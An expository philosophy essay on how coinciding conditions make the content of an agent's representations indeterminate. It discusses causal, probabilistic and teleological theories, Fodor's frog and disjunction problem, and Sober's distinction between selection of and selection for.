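# Co-extensive conditions and the indeterminacy of what an agent's representations are about

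## Representation, extension and intension

Philosophers of mental content ask what makes an agent's inner state about one thing and not another, such as why a given thought is about cats and not foxes. This is hard to answer partly because two things often occur together. If a state becomes active only where both are present, a complete record of its activity fits either of them equally well.

Suppose a simple agent lives in an enclosure where some sites are marked with a blue disc. Every marked site has food and a floor that shocks anything that steps on it, and unmarked sites have neither. When the agent sees a disc, an inner state, R, becomes active, and the agent approaches, eats and gets a shock. Because the disc, the food and the shock always occur together in the enclosure, R might mean that food is here, that a shock is here, that both are, or merely that there is a blue disc. The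 agent walks towards the shock as often as it walks towards the food, so its approach is not a reason to choose food over shock as the meaning of R, though most people will treat it as one.

### Being about something, and being wrong about it

A representation is an inner state that stands for some condition and can be right or wrong about it. The condition is its content. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, which for most causal theorists would be something like the firing of a neuron or a set of neurons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Different vehicles can carry the same kind of content. Grzankowski holds that pictures, like sentences, have propositional content, and that the difference between them lies in the vehicle. The same kind of vehicle can also carry different contents. The letters g-i-f-t mean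 a present in English and poison in German, and examining the ink would not show which meaning they have. Similarly, mapping every cell involved in R would describe its vehicle thoroughly but would not show what R is about.

A misrepresentation is a representation that occurs when the condition it stands for does not hold. Natural meaning, as philosophers call it, leaves no room for such error. Smoke in a forest means fire, and Colleen's spots mean measles, but if Colleen turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" has non-natural meaning, which it keeps even when she is well. Philosophers generally think thoughts have non-natural meaning too, and many go further and consider the capacity for error essential to representation. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example that a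 belief must be true on sunny days and false on other days to be the belief that today is sunny.

R is a natural sign of food, shock and the disc all at once. This is puzzling only when R can be wrong, because then it matters which of them R is about.

### Hearts and kidneys

The extension of a general term such as "mammal" is all the things the term is true of. Two terms can have the same extension but different meanings. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the standard example, suggesting that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension. Their meanings differ, because someone who understands both phrases would still have to examine animals to find out whether the phrases apply to the same ones.

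Quine used "intension" as another word for meaning, and he thought meanings were obscure and that we could do without them. In a more definite usage that is now common, a description's intension is what it picks out in each possible case, including cases that never occur. An animal with a heart and no kidneys is conceivable even if none has ever lived. Of Quine's two descriptions, only "creature with a heart" picks it out, so the two differ in intension.

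In the enclosure, "site with food" and "site with a shock" are co-extensive, and so is "site with a blue disc". (Nobody supposes that food and shocks go together everywhere.) Their intensions differ. Imagine that R becomes active at each of the following sites, because a disc is visible there. Whether R is right or wrong depends on its content:

| Site | If R means food | If R means shock | If R means food and shock | If R means blue disc |
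|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, food and shock (every actual site) | right | right | right | right |
| Disc and food, no shock | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Disc and shock, no food | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Disc alone | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Only the case in the top row ever occurs. The contents are very different, but the difference never shows during the agent's life.

The same point applies to sentences. If "shock" replaces "food" in "R is active when there is food", the sentence stays true as a summary of what has actually happened. The same replacement in "R means food" may produce a falsehood. Quine called a language extensional if any two terms true of the same objects can be swapped without turning a truth into a falsehood. He thought such a language adequate for classical mathematics and most of science, except where science uses words like "necessarily"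 or conditionals about what would have happened. Talk of meaning and belief does not fit into it either, since a child can believe that frogs have hearts and have no opinion about their kidneys.

Co-extensive conditions make it difficult to explain content by listing the circumstances in which a state occurs. Suppose food and shock are present in exactly the same cases, and a theorist says that R means food because R is active in all and only the cases where food is present. "Food" is in an extensional position in the clause after "because", so the clause stays true if "shock" replaces it. There is then an equally good reason to say that R means shock. The theorist can accept both results or assign R a content that covers both conditions. Otherwise, the explanation needs a further claim that may not stay true under the same substitution, such as a claim about what the agent would do at a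 site with food and no shock, or a claim that one property and not the other caused R.

Two representations may differ in content even if they are true in all the same possible cases. *Information and Content* gives the example of someone who believes that the Morning Star is wet and disbelieves that the Evening Star is, not knowing that they are the same planet. If they are necessarily the same planet, there is no possible case in which one is wet and the other is not.

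### The crude causal theory

Causation is the obvious thing to add. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, explained why it appeals to philosophers who want an account of representation in the terms of natural science, without mental or semantic notions. The older idea was resemblance, which is symmetric. A portrait resembles its sitter as much as the sitter resembles the portrait, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Causation has a direction, and it also singles out individuals. However alike two tigers are, only one of them left these tracks.

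In the theory's simplest form, a representation R means "an F is present" if and only if the presence of an F causes R every time R occurs. Fodor called this the crude causal theory and presented it as a theory in need of repair.

The theory that a state is about whatever always causes it cannot account for mistakes. Suppose Joan has an inner state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if small foxes sometimes cause the state, then its cause is always a cat or a small fox, not always a cat. According to the theory, the state is therefore about cats or small foxes, and Joan is right when she looks at the fox. The same problem arises for any other mistake, because anything that causes the state becomes part of its content.

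This is called the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. Fodor gave it a general form. Suppose some occurrences of a representation R come from situations of type S and the rest from situations of type T. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with S or T alone. If R's content is whatever it correlates with best, then R means "S or T".

Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, gives two reasons why the crude theory can't be rescued by dismissing the fox as a fluke and counting only reliable causes. First, the link becomes reliable again if the evening is described in enough detail, because a fox at that distance, in that light and at that angle will cause the state. Second, some errors are systematic. A person who regularly takes shrews for mice is regularly wrong, yet the crude theory implies that this person has a concept that covers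 shrews and applies it perfectly. Fodor's 1987 statement of the theory, which Cummins quotes, has a further problem, because it requires that all instances of the property cause the state as well as only instances of it. This would mean that Joan could never fail to notice a cat.

The problem at the feeding site differs from the disjunction problem, although "food or shock" is among the contents that fit R. Joan's state has causes that occur separately, cats on most days and a small fox on one, and the theory includes both in the state's content. If C is the set of cats and X the set of small foxes, C ∪ X is larger than C, so "cat" and "cat or small fox" have different extensions. At the feeding site, food and shock occur together. If F is the set of sites with food and S the set of sites with a shock, then F = S in the enclosure, and so F ∩ S = F ∪ S = F. "Food", "shock", "food and shock"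 and "food or shock" therefore all have the same extension.

The two problems need different solutions. A principled reason for setting the fox aside, perhaps that the light was bad or that Joan's eyes were not working properly, would solve her case. Such a reason would not help with R, because every encounter happens in good light with food and shock both present, so there is no odd case to set aside. Conversely, a theorist who had established that R means food and not shock would still have to explain why it does not mean "food or a blue disc painted on an empty site" when such a disc sets it off. How firmly food and shock are linked, whether by an accident of the enclosure or by something closer to a law of nature, is a separate question.

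### The frog

The best-known real animal in this literature is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets on the far side of a metal hemisphere to move small objects in front of the eye. They began by noting that a frog ignores stationary things and will starve among food that does not move. It chooses prey by size and movement alone, leaping at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one. A bit of dangled meat or almost any other small moving object fools it.

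Lettvin and colleagues named one group of fibres convexity detectors. These fibres responded to a small dark object with a sharp edge when it moved against its background, but not to the straight edge of a large object. The most telling test used a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved the photograph about, but it responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across it. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre did not respond. They wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

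Philosophers have since simplified the frog to an animal with one inner state, which is caused by small, dark, moving things and makes the tongue shoot out. They ask what that state is about. The usual candidates are that there is a fly, that there is food, and that there is something small, dark and moving. For the sake of argument, Fodor supposed that all flies in the frog's surroundings are small dark moving things and vice versa, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly describes as unrealistic. Where that assumption fails, the candidates differ over when the state is correct. When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, its state is wrong if it means fly, but right if it means food or small dark moving thing. When the frog snaps at a pellet on a thread, the state is right only if it means small dark moving thing. Even that content would be false if a fault in the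 frog let something large or motionless trigger the state.

### What makes it so, and how anyone could tell

What fixes R's content, or makes R mean food if it does, is a different question from how an observer could find out what R means. A portrait of Chairman Mao, an example Fodor borrows from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, illustrates the difference. If the portrait is faithful and shows a bald man, you can learn from it that Mao is bald. If Mao has a double, you can also learn that the double is bald, but the portrait is still of Mao. Fodor thinks we can learn about Mao from the picture because it portrays him, not the other way round.

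Lettvin and colleagues were considering the observer's question when they compared a fibre to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Somebody who can see the same patch of sky will soon work out the code. But suppose that every towering dark cloud in that part of the world brings hail. An observer watching the sky alongside him could not then tell whether a given code word means the cloud or the hail without waiting for a cloud that brings no hail, or arranging one. The man's report on that day would be good evidence of what the word means, but theories of content differ on whether it would also be part of what gives the word its meaning.

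Fodor uses a coin to show how little correlation alone does to fix content. The diameter of the coin in his pocket varies with the air temperature when his body temperature is constant, and with his body temperature when the air temperature is constant. He sees no reason to say that the coin represents one rather than the other. The height of a thermometer's column also depends on more than one thing, including a good vacuum in the tube, but when the vacuum fails we say that the thermometer misreads the air temperature, because someone made it to measure that. Nobody made the frog, and much of the dispute is about whether natural selection or learning can take the place of a maker. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, surveys causal, informational, teleological and structuralist accounts of content, along with some that start from conscious experience or from the stance of an interpreter.

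The answer affects which occasions count as mistakes, as the table of imagined sites shows, and how to explain what the agent does. If the agent goes to the disc because it registers food there, its behaviour is sensible, despite some harm to itself. Its behaviour needs much more explaining if what it registers is a shock. Not everyone thinks the answer matters this much. Frances Egan holds that content is a gloss which the scientist supplies and which lies, strictly speaking, outside the scientific theory. Mace and Roskies discuss and criticise her view in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. If Egan is right, choosing between "food" and "shock" for R means choosing the more useful description, and the same mechanism carries the agent to the disc either way.

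## Ways in which two conditions can coincide

Food and shock always occur together in the enclosure, but nothing about food or electricity requires this, and cutting the power to the floor would separate them. Other pairs of conditions are harder to separate, and some are inseparable. The difference matters because many proposals about content appeal to a case where one condition holds without the other, and inseparable pairs have no such case.

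### Local, lawful and necessary coincidences

A coincidence is local if it holds throughout the agent's habitat but the laws of nature allow exceptions. The feeding sites are an example, and a single site with food and a dead floor would break the coincidence. The habitat can be very large. Even if every creature on Earth with a heart also has a kidney, Quine's pair is local, because a surgeon could remove both of a patient's kidneys and leave the heart.

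A habitat has limits in time as well as in space, so philosophers can always invent conditions that coincide within it. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, considers the condition of being an insect before some future date or an airgun pellet after it. Every insect that the frog's ancestors caught met this condition, so their past catches fit it as well as they fit "insect". The two conditions would separate once the date passed, but someone could then choose a later date. Bergman answers that theorists of content may rely on a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances without explaining it, since much of philosophy needs that distinction anyway.

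A lawful coincidence has no exceptions anywhere, given the laws of nature. For example, light in a vacuum has a wavelength of 480 nanometres if and only if its photons each have an energy of about 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so no experimenter can expose a receptor to one property without the other. Observing one without the other would show that the supposed law was false and the coincidence only local. On the common view that the laws of nature could have been different, the two descriptions still differ in intension, because light of that wavelength would have a different photon energy in a possible world with a different Planck's constant.

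Two conditions coincide necessarily if it is impossible to meet one without meeting the other. For example, any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa. In such cases, observation can only show how an agent detects the condition. If you cover a triangle's corners with card, an animal that recognises triangles by their corners will fail to recognise it, while one that uses the sides may still succeed. This doesn't settle whether the two animals' states differ in content, a question that is harder to answer for a rabbit and a set of attached rabbit parts.

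Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, distinguishes a causal or lawful correlation between two conditions from a case where one condition necessitates the other. Necessitation can hold in only one direction. Being scarlet necessitates being red, but a crimson thing is red without being scarlet. The two conditions are therefore not co-extensive in general, though they would be in a habitat where every red thing was scarlet.

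### Causal chains and shared benefits

Two other relations produce rival contents even when the conditions often occur apart.

In the first, the conditions are links in one causal chain. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a snake and the snake-shaped impression it makes on the retina. A coiled rope can produce the impression without a snake, and a snake in long grass may produce no impression. Still, when a snake does set off an animal's inner state, it does so by way of the impression, so a theory that looks for the state's cause finds both. Philosophers call the task of explaining why the state is about the snake the distality problem. (Dretske's magnetic bacteria, which find oxygen-free mud by following a magnetic field, raise it too.)

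A snake and the visual impression of one are easy to separate, but separating them does not support the view that the animal's state is about the snake. If the animal sees a rope that looks like a snake, its state will probably follow the impression, because the impression is the nearer cause. If that settled what the state is about, seeing would only ever inform us about our own eyes. But when you see a chair across the room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, you represent a solid object at a distance. Otherwise you would not try to sit on it.

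In the second relation, several conditions or effects jointly explain one benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which natural selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin in a population of antelopes. The new haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They are then better nourished, resist disease better and leave more offspring. All these effects helped to spread the trait, so each is a candidate for its function. An observation could rule out the richer pasture, for instance, if it showed that antelopes with the new haemoglobin did just as well on bare high ground. But if every effect contributed, no observation will narrow the candidates to one.

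The frog's detector helped frogs survive by responding to small dark moving things and thereby bringing in food, and it would have done so even if many of those things had been inedible. On Neander's ordering of the candidate contents, the frog tracks dark specks in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's observation that choosing a content from the "speck" end makes the detector's state more reliable, while choosing one from the "food" end makes its being right more useful. Suppose that 70 of every 100 specks the frog snaps at are food, and that each piece of food is worth one unit of fitness. If the state means "speck", it is right all 100 times, and a correct occurrence is worth 0.7 units on average. If it means "food", it is right only 70 times, but each correct occurrence is worth a full unit. Without further argument, neither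 advantage is a reason to think that the frog's state has that content.

### A hundred visits to the feeding sites

When two conditions coincide perfectly, any state that correlates with one correlates equally with the other, so a theory based on correlation alone cannot determine which one the state represents. Suppose an observer records 100 of the agent's visits to sites in the enclosure. Food and shock are both present on 40 visits and both absent on 60. R is now slightly unreliable, as real detectors are. It is active on 36 of the 40 visits with food and shock and on 3 of the other 60.

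One way to measure how well R goes with food is to ask how probable food is when R is active. R is active on 39 visits, and food is present on 36 of them, so the probability is 36/39, or about 0.92. Another is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often R is active with food and without it:

(36/40) ÷ (3/60) = 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

A third measure, mutual information, is the average amount by which learning whether R is active reduces uncertainty about food. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For each combination of food or no food with R active or inactive, take the proportion of visits on which it occurs, and multiply this by the base-2 logarithm of that proportion divided by what it would be if food and R were independent. Then add the four results:

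0.36 log₂(0.36/0.156) + 0.04 log₂(0.04/0.244) + 0.03 log₂(0.03/0.234) + 0.57 log₂(0.57/0.366) ≈ 0.61 bits

The uncertainty about food was 0.97 bits to begin with, so R removes well over half of it.

If we replace "food" with "shock" throughout, the probability is still 36/39, the likelihood ratio is still 18 and the mutual information is still about 0.61 bits. No other measure of correlation would distinguish the two, because any measure of correlation between R's activity and a condition depends only on how often R is active, how often the condition holds and how often both happen. Those three numbers are the same for food and shock, and they would remain the same as each other after any number of further visits of the same sort.

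When R correlates equally well with food and shock, what it means depends on the theory of content. If R means any condition it correlates with well enough, it means both food and shock. A theory with this result is indeterminate by Bergman's definition, since it allows some representation to satisfy the conditions for having two or more contents. If R means only the condition it correlates with more strongly than any other, it means neither food nor shock.

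### Twenty visits that separate food from shock

The observer now arranges ten visits with food alone, and R is active on nine of them. On ten more visits with shock alone, R is active once. Over all 120 visits, the figures are as follows:

| Possible content | Probability of the condition given R | Probability of R given the condition | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
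| Food | 45/49 = 0.92 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 15.8 | 0.60 bits |
| Shock | 37/49 = 0.76 | 37/50 = 0.74 | 4.3 | 0.25 bits |
| Food and shock | 36/49 = 0.73 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.39 bits |
| Food or shock | 46/49 = 0.94 | 46/60 = 0.77 | 15.3 | 0.44 bits |

Food now does better than shock on every measure. The new visits establish that the agent's R responds to food with or without a shock and hardly responds to a shock alone, but they settle less about R's content. "Food or shock" does better than food in the first column, and "food and shock" ties with food in the second, so a theorist still has to say which measure counts and why.

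Separating one pair of conditions often leaves another pair together. If the observer put blue discs at the ten sites with food alone and none at the sites with shock alone, then the disc was present exactly when food was. Its figures are therefore the same as food's, and it is also still a candidate.

Whether the new visits should count depends on the theory of content. If the agent's history fixes content, R may have acquired its content during the first 100 visits, and the later ones would show only how R behaves now. Someone who thinks R means "food and shock" can then say that R was wrong on the nine visits when it was active and the food was harmless. Someone who thinks content depends on dispositions will reply that R was always disposed to respond to harmless food and that the observer has only now discovered this.

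Even a theorist who counts all the visits must decide how many of each kind to include. Suppose the habitat has 200 visits with shock alone instead of ten, and R is still active on a tenth of them, or 20. R is then active on 68 visits in all, 45 with food and 56 with a shock. The probability of food given R falls to 0.66, and the probability of a shock given R rises to 0.82. By that measure R has changed from a food detector into a shock detector, though nothing in the agent has changed.

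In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián object to theories that make content depend on how common things are. Their example is a predator with an inner state that makes it avoid honeybees. Harmless droneflies look like honeybees, and a dronefly is as likely as a bee to trigger the state. If droneflies are more common, most occurrences of the state are responses to droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián think the state is still about bees, or something dangerous, because otherwise the predator has no reason to avoid the insect. They write that, on such a theory, killing some bees could change what an animal's state is about.

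### Purely probabilistic theories of content

Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to explain content by causes and probabilities alone. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, defends a theory on which a state represents the item that can cause it and about which it carries the most mutual information. The theory explains mistakes as a normal result of noisy processing in the brain, without appealing to functions. Usher's probabilities cover the agent's dispositions as well as its past, so a defender can break the tie between food and shock by including visits that never took place. But the defender then faces the earlier problem of how many visits of each kind to include. Usher suggests using a neutral context, in which circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another.

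Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, ask whether any purely probabilistic causal theory of content can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Such a theory assigns a content to a state using only a list of conditions that can cause the state and the probabilities connecting them with it. To solve the disjunction problem, the theory should be able to assign the content "dog" rather than "dog or distant fox" when both animals cause a state R. To solve the distality problem, it should be able to select the dog, rather than the retinal image or some earlier cause of the dog's being there, when dogs cause R by way of that image.

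Their test is lenient. To pass either part, a theory needs only one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic, on which it gives the right answer. These are the basic rules they consider, with X as the content and P for probability:

| R means X if and only if | Can choose "dog" over "dog or fox" | Can choose "dog" over the retinal image |
|---|---|---|
| P(X given R) = 1 | no | no |
| P(R given X) = 1 | yes | no |
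| R makes X more probable | yes | no |
| P(X given R) is higher than for any rival | no | yes |
| P(R given X) is higher than for any rival | yes | no |
| R raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | yes | no |
| X raises the probability of R by more than any rival does | yes | no |

Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that the third rule leaves plenty of room for error, since R can raise the probability that a dog is present and still occur when there is no dog. But R also raises the probability of the retinal image, so the rule also allows R to be about the image.

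The fourth rule fails in the fox case because "dog or fox" is always more probable given R than "dog" is, which is the objection Fodor raised against the crude theory. For the same reason, "food or shock" had a higher value than "food" in the first column of the table of 120 visits.

The fifth rule fails with the retinal image because of how causal chains work. Roche and Sober assume that the image screens off the dog: once you know whether the image is present, learning whether there is a dog makes no further difference to the probability of R. It follows that

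P(R given dog) = P(image given dog) × P(R given image) + P(no image given dog) × P(R given no image)

P(R given dog) is a weighted average of the probability of R with the image and the lower probability of R without it, so it is below P(R given image) unless dogs always produce the image. Suppose dogs produce the image 90% of the time, and R occurs in 95% of cases with the image and 5% of cases without it. Then P(R given dog) is 0.86, while P(R given image) is 0.95.

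Artiga and Sebastián had already raised this worry about a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity should depend more closely on earlier stages of visual processing than on faces, so the theory would imply that it represents those stages. Roche and Sober prove that, on their assumptions, the fifth rule always leads to this kind of result.

The fourth rule avoids this problem because it uses the probability of a cause given R, rather than of R given the cause, and so favours common conditions. In Roche and Sober's example, the right content has a probability of 0.68 given R, while the nearer cause has 0.63 and the more distant one 0.64. The nearer cause has a lower prior probability, and R sometimes occurs without it.

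No rule in the table passes both parts. Roche and Sober also combine the rules into 240 hybrids, all of which fail. A hybrid that joins its rules with "and" requires "dog" to satisfy all of them, while one that joins them with "or" admits a rival content that satisfies any one. Replacing the rules with a standard correlation coefficient or a version of mutual information doesn't help, because both still favour the image.

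Roche and Sober found one rule that passes, which chooses the X for which P(X given R)² − P(X)² is greatest. They do not recommend it, since they see no reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The rule also fails a slightly harder test, in which dogs and foxes each make R more probable, as is ordinarily the case for a detector that mistakes one for the other.

Roche and Sober discuss a better reply, suggested by an anonymous referee. A dog looks different from the front and from the side, so it causes different retinal images on different occasions. If each image triggers R, a dog may be more probable given R than any particular image is. This reply uses a real fact about perception, and it weakens the argument from screening off because no single image carries all of the dog's influence on R. But it relies on the fourth rule, which can't exclude "dog or fox". Roche and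 Sober add that R may be at least as good a sign of the disjunction "this image or that image or another" as it is of a dog. To exclude that disjunction, a theorist needs an objection to disjunctive contents that doesn't come from the probabilities.

Eliasmith, who also defends a statistical theory, instead rules out any candidate for what R represents that the brain's computations connect to R. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this does not rule out the light travelling from the dog to the eye, and that it wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body. Many philosophers also think that computation has to be defined in terms of representations, which would make the proposal partly circular.

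Roche and Sober's proofs cover only the rules they consider, and they do not conclude that the whole approach is hopeless. Perfect coincidence is a worse problem for the approach than either of the two they raise, because no purely probabilistic rule can single out food over shock from the first 100 visits alone.

A theory can add something else, such as R's function. Artiga and Sebastián favour this, but they note an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to keep correlation central. If a state correlates best with something near the senses, but its function makes it about something further away, it is unclear what the correlation contributes to its content.

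## Whether selection can favour one of two coinciding properties

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The two go together in every healthy animal, but biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood and that the noise is a by-product. If some fact about hearts justifies this distinction, a similar fact about R might justify saying that R is for detecting food and not shocks, although the two coincide at every site in the enclosure.

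### What a trait is for

Most philosophers who appeal to functions look for the justification in history. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection, or a process like it, favoured traits of that type. The account builds on Larry Wright's idea from the 1970s that hearts are there because they pump blood. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later explained the "because" by natural selection. On Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and caused selection of the genotype behind the organ. Pumping blood meets both conditions, while thumping presumably meets neither.

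Because the definition concerns past organs of the same type, an organ can have a function it cannot perform. If damage stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, secreting melatonin is still its function. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation in the same way. If Joan's state has the function of occurring when there is a cat, it misrepresents when a fox sets it off. Fred Dretske turned to functions for this reason. He started from indication, which, like natural meaning, leaves no room for error, and then proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

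Philosophers disagree about which parts of a trait's history determine its function. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying, so on some versions of the account only recent selection counts. Kingsbury, who defends the account against recent critics, suggests that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function. These refinements do not help if selection cannot favour an organ for one of two effects that always occur together.

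### Fodor's argument

Fodor raised this objection in 1990. Applied to the frog, it goes like this:

1. Frogs that snapped when a certain inner state occurred caught flies, and so left more offspring than frogs that did not snap.
2. In the frogs' habitat, all flies were small dark moving things and all small dark moving things were flies.
3. Every snap at a fly was therefore also a snap at a small dark moving thing, and brought in the same meal.
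4. So a frog whose state meant "fly" and a frog whose state meant "small dark moving thing" would have snapped on the same occasions and left equally many offspring.
5. Natural selection favours one kind of frog over another only if the two differ in survival or reproduction.
6. The history of selection therefore does not make the state mean one of these things and not the other.

Real habitats do not satisfy step 2, but a theory of content should still specify what the state would mean in a habitat that did.

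Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) restated the problem as one about substitution. Replacing "flies" with "small dark moving things" keeps "Selection favoured frogs that snap at flies" true, but may make "Selection favoured frogs for snapping at flies" false, so a theory of content needs the second sentence. Fodor thought that any account of what makes it true had to involve counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If selection favoured frogs for snapping at flies, the same frogs would have done badly where most small dark moving things were pellets.

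Fodor could think of only two things that might make such a counterfactual true. One is somebody's purpose. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the zinnias that fetch the best prices always have the most elaborate roots, she is still selecting for price and not for roots, because given her purpose she would choose a high-priced plant with plain roots over a low-priced one with elaborate roots. Natural selection has no purposes, so this cannot make the counterfactual true in its case. The other possibility is a law that creatures with one trait outcompete creatures with another. Fodor doubted that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so much on circumstances. Being green, for example, hides an animal from predators among green leaves but may also hide it from mates.

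In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the argument about mental content to adaptation in general. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) reconstructs their argument in four premises. The first is that if there was selection for pumping blood and not for thumping, then certain counterfactuals are true. The second is that these counterfactuals are true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits are selected for. The third is that natural selection is mindless, and the fourth is that there are no such laws. It follows from these premises that there was no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that there can be no theory of adaptation.

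They meant that there is no such fact, not merely that biologists cannot discover it. They did not deny that one of two coinciding traits may cause reproductive success while the other does not, and they accepted that experiments can separate causes from correlations in ordinary cases. For example, someone who wants to know whether the whisky or the ice made them tipsy can try each without the other.

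### Selection of and selection for

Sober thinks this concession defeats Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument. In 1984 he had distinguished selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of any trait that spreads through a selection process, even if it only accompanies a useful trait. There is selection for a trait only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. If pumping blood caused success and thumping did not, then by definition there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had asked what mechanism connects a trait's causing success with selection for the trait. Sober replies that no mechanism could connect them, because they are the same thing.

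Sober's illustration is a toy containing balls of three sizes. The largest balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. The toy also contains several discs, with large holes in the top one and smaller holes in each disc below. When you turn the toy the right way up and shake it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small. "They reached the bottom because they were small" is true and "they reached the bottom because they were green" is false, although all and only the small balls are green. Replacing "small" with "green" makes the explanation false because of how the holes sort the balls, not because of anyone's beliefs or purposes.

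In a note to his 2008 paper, Fodor came close to accepting this. He wrote that the relevant counterfactuals about a similar device rest on the structure of its mechanism. He objected that competition is central to Darwinian selection but absent from the device, which would sort a single marble in the same way. This difference is real, but it does not mean that we must choose between purposes and laws. A frog has mechanisms too, and its gut gets nourishment from a fly but not from a pellet, whatever their colour.

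Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini made two further objections to the toy. The first was that we understand it because we know its internal structure, while evolutionary theory is supposed to explain fitness by external, ecological conditions. Sober answers that the sorting depends on how the balls' sizes relate to the holes' sizes, just as fitness depends on how organisms relate to their surroundings. The second was that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, since someone sifting flour wants the small grains and someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees, and says he had stipulated that the aim was to reach the bottom. If the aim were instead to stay at the top, the toy would still select for a size and not for a colour. Natural selection needs no stipulation, because it favours whatever improves survival and reproduction.

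Sober also rejects the argument that there are no laws of selection. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, but there is still a law of gravity. His example of a law about selection is Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Since every animal has one mother and one father, the males of a generation have as many offspring between them as the females do. If 80 males and 20 females produce 200 young, a female has ten on average and a male has 2.5. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, parents who produce only daughters can then expect more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons. We can use the model to work out what would happen even in populations that never existed, which Fodor said a law would have to let us do. Sober thinks that such models are true a priori, and that whether to call them laws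 is mostly a question of terminology.

### When both properties are causes

Sober's distinction refutes the general claim that there cannot be selection for only one of two coinciding traits. It would also settle the frog's case if one of the two candidate contents were like colour in the toy. The table below compares the two cases. For the toy, the first property is being small and the second is being green. For the frog, the first is being a small dark moving thing and the second is being food.

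| Properties present | Does the ball reach the bottom? | Does the frog get a meal? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes |
| First only | yes | no |
| Second only | no | no |
| Neither | no | no |

If only the top and bottom rows ever occur, the toy and the frog have identical records. They differ in the second row. A small red ball would reach the bottom of the toy, so its colour makes no difference. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no meal, and frogs starve among flies that do not move, so both properties matter for the frog.

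Fodor's counterfactual is therefore true, since the frogs would have done badly among pellets, and this seems to favour "food". But the same frogs would also have done badly among pale or motionless flies, which seems to favour "small dark moving thing". Both counterfactuals keep the frog's eye as it is. A frog that could recognise flies of any colour would do well among pale flies, but no ancestor of the frog had such an eye. To get a single content from counterfactuals, a theorist has to say which of them count, and Sober's definition of "selection for" does not specify this.

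The feeding sites are an easier case, at least for choosing between food and shock. Suppose that agents with R evolved in the enclosure, and that each meal adds three units of fitness and each shock subtracts one. An approach then gains two units. It would gain three without the shock and lose one without the food. R spread because approaching brought food, despite the shocks. A state can be for detecting something harmful, such as a predator, if it makes the animal flee, because fleeing helps when a predator is there. But a shock never makes approaching more beneficial. So a history of selection can give us a reason to choose food over shock, which correlation could not. It does not rule out the blue disc, because an agent at an unmarked site would have walked past the food.

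Many defenders of teleosemantics have used Sober's distinction to try to exclude contents like "blue disc" too. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, objected that this treats complementary descriptions of a function as mutually exclusive. Marc Artiga, in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, argues that both the defenders and Goode and Griffiths misuse Sober's analysis in important respects, but he agrees with Goode and Griffiths that the distinction cannot solve the indeterminacy problem.

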